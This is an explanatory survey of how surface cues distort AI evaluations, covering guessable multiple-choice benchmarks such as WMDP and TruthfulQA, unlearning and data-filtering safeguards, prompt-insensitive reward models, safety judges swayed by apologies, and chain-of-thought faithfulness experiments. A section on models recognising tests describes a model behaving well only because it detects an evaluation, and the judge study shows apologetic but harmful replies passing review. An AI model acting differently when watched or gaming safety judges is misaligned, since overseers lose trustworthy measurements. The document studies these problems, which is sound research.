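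Balepur and colleagues also tested whether the flagged questions inflate ordinary scores. Ten models that were shown the full questions averaged 77% on both the flagged and the unflagged ones, and removing the flagged questions didn't change the models' ranking. But if many questions were flagged because of lucky guesses, we would expect little difference. On SuperGPQA, where luck explains fewer of the flags, the models scored higher on the flagged questions, 53% compared with 47%.

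### Rewriting the options or removing them

Benchmark designers can sometimes remove a cue by changing one option. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

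Rewriting options on a large scale can cause other problems. BenchMarker rated 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions as having implausible wrong options, up from 7% in MMLU, and 22% as having more than one correct answer, up from 10%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option.

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether it matches the official one. They tested this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose written answers a rule-based program can check. They measured agreement with that program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice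 scoring and the program disagreed, multiple choice marked the answer correct and the program did not. Choices-only cues are only one possible reason, since a model can also guess or pick the option closest to a rough calculation.

Many existing questions, such as those that ask which of several statements is true, can't be answered without their options. When Chandak and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro for questions that could be, about 5,500 of the 12,000 remained. After further checks, human annotators removed a large share of the questions on law, psychology and history.

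## Safety evaluations passed or failed on surface cues

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Subject experts wrote the questions to measure hazardous knowledge indirectly, through related material that is harmless in itself. Researchers use WMDP to estimate how much a model knows about dangerous topics and to check whether a safeguard has removed that knowledge. If the answer options give away the answers, a model can look more dangerous than it is, and a safeguard can look less effective than it is.

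O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gave three models only the answer options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which have four options each. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. On 405 questions (31.81%), all three models chose the correct answer.

Three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20 questions (1,273/4³ ≈ 19.9). At their actual scores, they would all be right on only about 179 if their successes were unrelated. So some sets of options must lead all three models to the right answer. Llama 3.3 probably didn't memorise the answers, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release. But Balepur and colleagues argue that a model can sometimes work out the missing question, so some of the 405 answers may reflect real knowledge of biology.

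### A safeguard tested with and without the guessable questions

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing documents about a dangerous topic from the training data keeps a model from learning about it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

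To measure knowledge more reliably, the researchers deleted the 405 questions that all three models had answered blind. The remaining 868 form WMDP-Bio Robust. The scores below come from models that saw the full questions:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
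| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

On the full set, the filtered models score 15 to 16 points above chance, which suggests that a good deal of hazardous knowledge got past the filters. On the robust questions, they score only 9 to 10 points above chance. The filters' effect in points also looks larger on the full set, where the strong filter lowers the score by 12.9 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust questions. As a share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score, though, the strong filter removes almost the same amount on both, 46% and 47%. The weak filter removes 42% on the full set and 51% on the robust questions.

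The guessable questions also affect which filter looks better. The strong filter comes out ahead by 1.3 points on the full set, but that lead comes entirely from the shortcut questions. On the robust questions, the weak filter is ahead by 0.8 points, or about seven questions, so the two are practically level. (The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, not 39.9%, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.)

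Scores drop most on the shortcut questions, by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one. A rule such as "pick the longest option" requires no biology, so removing biology documents should barely affect it. The unfiltered model therefore probably used real knowledge on many of these questions, and deleting all 405 discards some valid ones.

The robust set also contains cues. Subtracting the 405 deleted questions from the three models' choices-only results gives accuracies of 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the remaining 868. The filtered models score about the same with the question as Llama 3.3 does without it, so some of their remaining 9 to 10 points could come from the options.

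O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran a second test without showing the model the options together. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. This method works for 1,076 of the questions, and the filtered models scored at about chance on them.

Which safeguard did better also depended on the question format. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to disrupt its internal representation of a topic. Circuit breaking did better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model saw no options. Anyone choosing between the two would need to know which format better measured the knowledge they cared about.

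A failed experiment also suggests that the models relied on surface cues. The researchers trained the filtered models further on documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting this to reduce their knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models answer the questions using heuristics. They did not test this by removing the questions.

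The researchers ruled out another explanation for the filtered models' low scores, that they were less used to multiple-choice questions. Training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised scores on the robust set by only about two points in both filtered and unfiltered models.

### Unlearning and the longest option

Other safeguards try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues reported 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. A program that always picks the longest option could therefore score about as well as Farrell and colleagues' test model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2B, which scored 44.0% with the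 full questions.

Farrell and colleagues wanted to test unlearning only on questions the model knew. They put each question's four options in all 24 orders and kept the 172 questions that Gemma answered correctly every time. This excludes answers that depend on an option's position, but not those that depend on its wording, because a model that always picks the longest option will pick the same one in every order.

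The researchers then cut the flow of information from question to answer by removing the questions. Gemma still answered 39 of the 172 correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices, and 72 in at least 20 orders. A safeguard that erased the model's knowledge of the biology behind these questions could therefore look less effective than it was, because the model could still answer them.

An unlearning method can also look more effective than it is. Farrell and colleagues compared their own method with an established one called RMU, which lowered Gemma's WMDP score with little damage elsewhere. After RMU, the model chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always chooses A will be right about a quarter of the time, whatever it still knows. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from the model choosing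 A more often, not from lost knowledge.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) suspect that guessable questions made their safeguard look weaker on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They tried to restore the removed knowledge with further training and checked which questions rose in accuracy. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions that did, compared with 14% of the seven that did not.

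Those percentages correspond to 11 questions and one question. If length were unrelated to recovery, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang did not test the model with the questions removed, so their explanation remains a suggestion.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a WMDP score free of surface cues would measure a model's knowledge, not whether the model would refuse to share it.

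### Truthfulness and the form of the answer

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but the form of the answer options can also reveal which one is correct. The original multiple-choice version had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question (TurnTrout, 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA*; TurnTrout is Turner's pseudonym). Their working implementation, which used a language model to compare the options, scored about two-thirds.

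The procedure combines two tricks. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true, since only one can be correct. For example, "the wall is easily visible from the Moon" can't be the only right answer if "the wall is visible from the Moon" is also an option. The second is to pick the odd one out.

Both tricks work because of how the benchmark's designers wrote the answers. As they explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, their reply to Turner, they originally intended models to write their own answers. They included many paraphrases of the same falsehood so that graders could recognise it in different forms. When these paraphrases are used as multiple-choice options, they reveal which answers are wrong.

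The designers replaced the old format with a choice between one true and one false answer. They argued that earlier results were probably valid, because models had scored similarly on both versions and nearly all did better with two options. If the extra options in the old format had helped, capable models should have done better on it.

This is only weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 75% with two options and 60% with five. The tricks could add up to 15 points to its five-option score without raising it above its two-option score.

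The two-option version has a different weakness. A fine-tuned model can choose correctly 83% of the time without the question, as Chandak and colleagues found, but that result does not identify the cues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to find them with a much simpler classifier. It uses only six features of an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
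- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its tokens
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the count of negations lowered its accuracy to 62.5%, a much larger drop than removing any other feature caused. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But a model that denied everything would look more truthful than it was.

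Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure to remove the pairs that most reinforce these cues. For each pair *i* of true and false answers, it calculates

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|

β_f is the weight that the classifier gives to feature *f*, and Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. The program deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats. It stops once the classifier is close to chance, then restores any deleted pairs that it can without exceeding the limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%.

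The rankings of 14 open-weight models on the original and cleaned sets were very similar (correlation 0.915), so these six features probably had little influence on which models ranked higher. The cleaned set may still contain other cues, such as those Chandak and colleagues' model detected.

Models trained on the benchmark do pick up the cues, though. The researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs, which they checked by hand, where the false answer had the negation, hedging or extra length and the true answer was a plain statement. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, trained as a classifier on the original TruthfulQA, scored 26.7% on these pairs. The same model scored 45.0% when trained on the cleaned version instead. Guessing would score about 50%, so the much lower first score suggests that the classifier had learned to prefer answers that merely looked true.

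Benchmarks for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, can contain even stronger cues. In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, while the accurate ones average 2.3. The six-feature classifier gives a randomly chosen accurate answer a better score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 97% of the time. The later benchmark HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the classifier did equally well on those. A detector could therefore score high on much of HaluBench without comparing the answers with any facts.

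### Reward models and swapped prompts

Surface cues can also affect the training meant to make a chatbot safe. In a common method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The chatbot then learns to write responses that score well. The reward model has to score each response in light of its prompt, because "I can't help with that" is a good reply to some requests and a bad one to others.

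Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why the usual training doesn't require this. The reward model gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score r(x, y). For two responses A and B, the probability that it assigns to a person preferring A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δr)), where Δr = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap Δr in favour of the preferred response. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can ignore the prompt and widen the gap using features of the responses alone, such as their length.

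The researchers took two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, an existing reward model, and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the responses' scores stayed centred on their original values, so the model's preferences depended mostly on the responses rather than the prompts.

Some of that preference may be reasonable, because clear writing is better than confused writing under almost any prompt, and a response often reveals what the user asked. But a model that scores responses this way is unreliable when the same response is right for one prompt and wrong for another.

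Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. They choose the prompt-free part so that, once it is subtracted, the model favours neither response on average over the possible prompts. Suppose response A beats response B by 3 points under one prompt and by 1 point under another, and the two prompts are equally likely. The prompt-free part is 2 points, and subtracting it leaves A ahead by 1 under the first prompt and behind by 1 under the second.

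Their training method prioritizes pairs with a small prompt-free gap. They first tried it on data in which people had preferred the longer response in 80% of the pairs. Ordinary training produced a strong preference for length, and the reward model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With the new method, it averaged 55.8%.

A second experiment was similar to a positive control, because the right preference depended on the prompt. The researchers copied existing pairs, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preference to match. Without the prompts, the copies had the same two responses as the originals but opposite labels. Ordinary training on this mixture lowered the RewardBench average from 52.0% to 46.4%, while the new method lowered it only to 51.6%.

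The method also helped on ordinary data. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 67% to 81%. This suggests that relying too much on the responses alone had made the model worse at judging safety, although the method also changes which examples the model learns from most.

### Apologies that make a response look safer

Many safety evaluations use a language model as a judge, for example to decide which of two responses is less harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether such judges respond to the content or to phrases that often accompany safe responses. They used 11 models and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. People had already labelled the safer response in each pair.

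This experiment inserts a cue instead of cutting information. In one example, the original response is a list of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The altered response adds an apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot respond before the same tweets. The two are equally harmful, so a good judge should call it a tie.

Most judges preferred the version with the apology, and larger models were not always more reliable judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant subtracted how often each judge chose the original response from how often it chose the one with the apology. The difference was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was nearly neutral at −2, while Command R preferred the version without an apology by 49 points.

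The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 points, and the largest increase was again with GPT-4 Turbo. The order of the responses had a larger effect, shifting one judge's results by 29 points. Fake citations, which the researchers had expected to make a response look safer to judges, usually had the opposite effect.

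Researchers usually check a judge by how often it agrees with people, which can hide its reliance on surface cues. If 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people much of the time, but it will wrongly pass a model that apologises and still complies with a harmful request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to such phrases. Combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

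The judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The study also did not test how many verdicts would stay the same if the harmful content were removed. The results show that an apology can change a verdict, but not how often apologies decide verdicts in ordinary evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety evaluation is meant to show how a model behaves in real use. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well for that reason alone, so signs of a test are another cue that can produce a good score.

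If a new model takes fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, it may really behave better, or it may only be better at recognising tests. To find out which, researchers would have to remove the signs of a test and see whether the good behaviour continued.

Measuring recognition is itself difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does it by giving a model a transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. The benchmark has 20 such questions, and the score for a transcript is the share of answers that point to an evaluation:

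P(eval) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ

K is the number of questions asked, and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question *k* points to an evaluation and 0 otherwise. Seventeen questions ask directly about evaluation. The other three are indirect, because the word "evaluation" could lead a model to look for keywords. One of these asks whether the conversation seems to have developed naturally, with informal phrasing and spontaneous follow-ups.

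Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary chat. But the two kinds of prompt tend to look different. A test prompt might have a numbered question and four lettered options, while a chat prompt might be a casual sentence. A probe can separate them by layout alone, in which case its high accuracy would be weak evidence that the model recognises a test.

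Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by rewriting prompts in a different format and matching their lengths, and found that the probes mainly followed the format. The study used only linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't rule out real recognition of evaluations in that model, let alone in much larger ones.

Layout may not fully explain even these probes' results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that Devbunova's work also shows a probe can pick up a real signal of context if its training examples separate format from context. For example, the training data could include test questions written as casual chat and ordinary requests laid out like exam questions, so that layout no longer indicates which prompts are tests. A probe that still works on such prompts is better evidence that the model represents the difference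 between a test and real use, but it does not show that the model behaves differently because of it.

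## Chains of thought with their order destroyed

Researchers can also disconnect the steps in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. In a long calculation, each step usually depends on earlier ones. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, tested whether a model that reads a finished chain needs its steps in order.

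One model writes a chain of thought for a question. Wang and Wei alter this text, which they call a rationale, and insert it into a second model's conversation as if the second model had written it. They then ask for only the letter of the answer. They take the answer from the probabilities of the next token, so the second model cannot write out any reasoning of its own first.

They alter the rationale in three main ways:

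- They shuffle the sentences and leave each one intact.
- They shuffle all the words across the whole text.
- They cut the text into blocks of *n* words and shuffle the blocks, keeping the order inside each block.

Shuffling the rationale "twelve minus five leaves seven and seven doubled is fourteen" in blocks of three words (*n* = 3) might produce "seven doubled is fourteen leaves seven and twelve minus five". With *n* = 1, every word is shuffled individually.

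Their main experiment pairs a stronger writer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a weaker reader, Qwen2.5-14B, because the rationale then helps the reader more and any loss is easier to see. The scores below pool 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions. They differ slightly between versions of the paper:

| Text given to the reader | Accuracy | Accuracy in another version |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| Full rationale | 84.2% | 83.9% |
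| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | – |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | – | 76.5% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 66.5% |

Shuffling the sentences lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, or about ten questions out of 1,500. Even a rationale with all its words shuffled, which a person could hardly read, raises accuracy by about 20 points.

### Gap recovery

To measure how much short runs of words add to a shuffled heap of them, Wang and Wei use a gap-recovery statistic:

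GR(n) = (A_n − A_words) / (A_top − A_words)

A_n is the accuracy with blocks of *n* words, A_words the accuracy with all the words shuffled, and A_top the accuracy with the larger structure in place. If A_top is the score with only the sentences shuffled, three-word blocks give

GR(3) = (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 63%

Wang and Wei's formula uses the full rationale's score as A_top, which would make this 60%. But their results table gives the sentence-shuffled text a value of exactly 1 everywhere, so they seem to have used the sentence-shuffled score there. The choice matters little here because the two scores are close.

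Gap recovery excludes the part of the benefit that doesn't depend on word order. The full rationale raises the score by 34.3 points compared with no rationale. Shuffled words alone provide 57% of that gain, and three-word blocks provide 83%.

Wang and Wei define the critical window as the smallest *n* they tested that recovers more than half the gap, and put it at two or three words in many settings. They report results for four pairings of writer and reader on three benchmarks, and three words or fewer are enough in eight of the twelve combinations. On MMLU-Pro, two of the four pairings need five words, because with three-word blocks Qwen2.5-14B recovers only 35% of the gap when reading its own rationales, and GPT-4o mini recovers 42% when reading its own.

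Results on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, are less regular. The main pairing recovers 54% with three words, while Qwen3.5 reading its own rationales needs five and GPT-4o mini needs eight. GPT-4o mini's recovery also falls from 45% to 26% between two and three words and reaches 148% at twenty. These swings suggest that the gap in the ratio's denominator is small, which makes the ratio unstable, as with retention near chance.

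The block length needed also varies in open-ended mathematics, where the reader writes its own answer. Short blocks recover most of the benefit on GSM8K's school problems, but the harder MATH500 problems need longer blocks. Wang and Wei suggest that this is because a mathematical expression takes up more tokens than a short factual association.

### What the controls rule out

To check whether the reader was copying the answer, Wang and Wei removed every sentence that declared one, such as "the answer is C". These sentences made up 3 to 11% of the text. Accuracy barely changed, even when the remaining sentences were shuffled. When the researchers cut the rationale progressively from the end, accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden drop where the conclusion had been.

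Deleting the correct answer's value wherever it appeared, including inside equations, caused a moderate drop but left most of the benefit. Replacing it with the value from a wrong option caused a larger drop, yet the reader seldom chose that option. So the reader does more than repeat a visible answer.

But the reader may have very little left to work out. One MMLU-Pro question gives P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A or B) = 0.9, and asks for P(A and B). The rationale adds 0.8 and 0.5 to get 1.3, then finishes with P(A and B) = 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. That last equation gives the answer wherever it appears in the text, and removing sentences like "the answer is G" does not remove it. If the 0.4 is removed too, "1.3 − 0.9" remains, and the reader only has to do one subtraction.

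The researchers replaced rationales with Wikipedia passages of similar length to test whether any text on the right topic would help. The average benefit was about zero or slightly negative. This rules out general background as the explanation, but a passage about probability doesn't contain the numbers in this question, let alone 1.3. A rationale for the same question with its intermediate results removed would be a closer comparison.

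Shuffling the question instead, with no rationale present, works much like a positive control. The reader needed considerably longer blocks to keep the benefit of the question text, so language models can't make sense of every scrambled input. Wang and Wei conclude that the useful signal in a rationale is unusually local. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a rationale often restates the same quantities several times, while a question may give a condition only once.

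Grammar isn't essential either. The researchers had a language model compress each sentence to a phrase of 5 to 15 words, which shortened the rationales by 85 to 90%. The phrases kept nearly all the benefit of the full rationales on MMLU-Pro and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

### Reading a finished chain and writing one

None of this shows that the model that wrote the chain could have worked without order. In the probability question, it needed 1.3 before it could subtract 0.9. Once both results are written down, another model can use them in any order. Wang and Wei limit their claim to reading, but their subtitle, "Local co-occurrence rather than global derivation", could easily suggest that no derivation took place, when it may have been finished before the experiment began.

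The same pattern appears when reasoning models read their own chains of thought. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and CodeElo, a set of programming problems. They shuffled each chain, then supplied the start of the reply, such as "Thus, the answer is", to make the model answer immediately.

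| Model | AIME, original | AIME, lines shuffled | AIME, words shuffled | CodeElo, original | CodeElo, lines shuffled | CodeElo, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 63.5% | 61.0% | 27.2% |

Shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point on the mathematics but by 2.5 to 9.6 points on the code. The abstract reports the smaller drop without limiting it to mathematics. An AIME answer is a whole number that usually appears in the chain, whereas a CodeElo answer is a program that the model has to write out with its lines in the right order.

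Chen and colleagues also masked parts of GPT-OSS's mathematics chains. Hiding every occurrence of the right answer lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, and shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%. This small further drop may not mean that order is unnecessary when the answer is hidden, because the remaining lines can still make the answer easy to compute. One of their examples asks for the sum of all number bases with a certain property, and the chain finds the bases 21 and 49, then writes 21 + 49 = 70. With the 70 masked, the model can still do the addition in one step, wherever the line is.

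Line order mattered more when less of the surrounding text remained. When the researchers removed the question and masked all the letters in the chain, but left the answer visible, accuracy was 92.8% with the lines in order and 54.0% with them shuffled. Without words to explain the numbers, position may be one of the few clues left to which number is the answer. When they masked the answer too, accuracy was 18.8% with the lines in order and 3.6% with them shuffled.

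Without any chain, DeepSeek scored 0% on AIME when it had to answer at once but 46.3% when it could write freely, because it solved many of the problems from scratch. Letting a model continue writing can therefore hide the damage done by a cut.

### Truncating and corrupting a chain

Older experiments removed or changed steps instead of shuffling them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning or the reasoning only justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. The experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests.

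In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer each time. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on ARC and OpenBookQA, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model already scored 96% on ARC-Easy without a chain, so a chain could improve few of its answers. On AQuA, a chain raised its score from 28% to 43%.

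In the corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct result is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence had 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake affected the later steps and, through them, the answer.

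Corrupting the chain ranked the eight tests in much the same order as truncating it. Replacing the whole chain with dots gave no improvement over having no chain, so the extra tokens alone did not help. On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models rely less on the chain for tasks they can already do.

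Corruption tests can overstate how much a model relies on the late steps of a solution, because those steps often include the stated answer. Solutions in GSM8K, for example, usually end with "The answer is" and a number. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that putting errors into the last third of these solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 points. After Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so most of the original drop came from corrupting the stated answer.

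Garcia then kept the reasoning correct and changed only the final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 63 to 100% of the time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B only 1%. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters similarly tend to copy whichever number comes last before the answer marker in an arithmetic solution.

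A wrong answer in the chain can still mislead larger models, however. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about several paragraphs of text, which the models could still see when they answered. Replacing the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40 to 64% of previously correct answers wrong. Deleting the step closest to a necessary piece of evidence made 5 to 16% wrong. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the replacement made 40 to 47% wrong. In Garcia's test, by contrast, the correct calculation remained in view and contradicted the false conclusion.

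Current reasoning models can also repair a damaged chain. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut off the chains of nine open-weight models at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They then made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue. On 600 mathematics problems that all nine models had originally solved, the models usually still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. Results were worst for small models and early interruptions.

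The models often wrote much more in order to recover. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chains of QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models in the test, by 167%. After a disruption, the models typically wrote something like "Wait" and returned to the problem. Paraphrasing the chain so far reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. The paraphrases removed many of these expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style.

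In this experiment, a correct answer after a step is damaged doesn't show that the step was unnecessary, because the model may have worked it out again. Success depends more on which model continues the chain than on which model began it. When QwQ-32B took over damaged chains from weaker models, it solved 97 to 98% of the problems by the five-out-of-eight standard, while the smallest model solved about 67% when it took over from stronger ones.

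### Evidence that writing needs order

Some truncation tests suggest that models don't usually settle on an answer before they write. Garcia found that fewer than 5% of final answers were fixed early in the chain. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured which option a medical model preferred after each step. If the model had chosen first and justified the choice afterwards, the final option should have been likely from the start and stayed stable, but the results showed the opposite.

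The written steps also affect the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found that small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored about 10 points higher on MATH-500 with their reasoning than without it. Changing the models' activations at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer.

The clearest evidence about order comes from training models on shuffled chains. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematical chains, which raised its average over four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Shuffling all the steps in the training chains eliminated the gain, leaving the average at 56.1%. Training on chains that reached wrong answers still gave 63.1%, and training on chains with 70% of their digits replaced at random gave 62.0%.

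The reading experiments found nearly the opposite. In those, models could answer from shuffled lines but not from chains with all their digits masked. More than 92% of responses from models trained on shuffled steps opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The responses also referred to earlier calculations and cases that did not exist.

Two of the four benchmarks are small, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences between these averages mean little. The ten-point loss from shuffling is harder to dismiss because accuracy fell on all four. It shows that a model needs ordered examples to learn to write useful chains, but not how far back the trained model has to attend at each step. A more direct test of that is to block attention between steps while the model writes.

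## Blocking attention between reasoning steps

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tests which steps in a chain of thought depend on which earlier ones. The method keeps a model's written reasoning intact and blocks attention to one sentence at a time. Unlike shuffling a rationale, this changes only which parts of the text can pass information to one another, not the text itself.

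The researchers studied R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions average 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

One problem is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplies five by four and gets 20 in sentence 8. This is wrong, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 12 the model raises the possibility that a leading zero matters, and in sentence 13 it suggests converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430 in sentence 32, which is between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so in sentence 41 it concludes that the number has 19 bits. It then points out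 the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros explain the difference.

### Attention suppression

To suppress a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues masked all attention to it from later tokens, in every layer and every head. They ran the model over the same solution again and compared its predictions for each later token with the predictions it made without the mask. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

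D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

P(v) is the probability of token *v* without the mask, and Q(v) is its probability with the mask. The divergence is zero if the mask changes nothing. Suppose the model gives "19" a 90% probability and "20" a 10% probability. If the mask changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. The researchers took the logarithm of the divergence at each token and averaged it over each later sentence, which gives one number for every pair of sentences.

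In the base-16 solution, suppressing sentence 12 had an unusually strong effect on sentence 66, 54 sentences later. This makes sense because sentence 12 raises the possibility of a leading zero, and no sentence in between mentions it. Suppressing sentence 32, where the model first reaches 419,430, had a strong effect on sentence 59, where the model confirms the figure after recalculating it. These links suggest that the model uses distant steps, but the researchers picked them from the peaks in a single solution's results.

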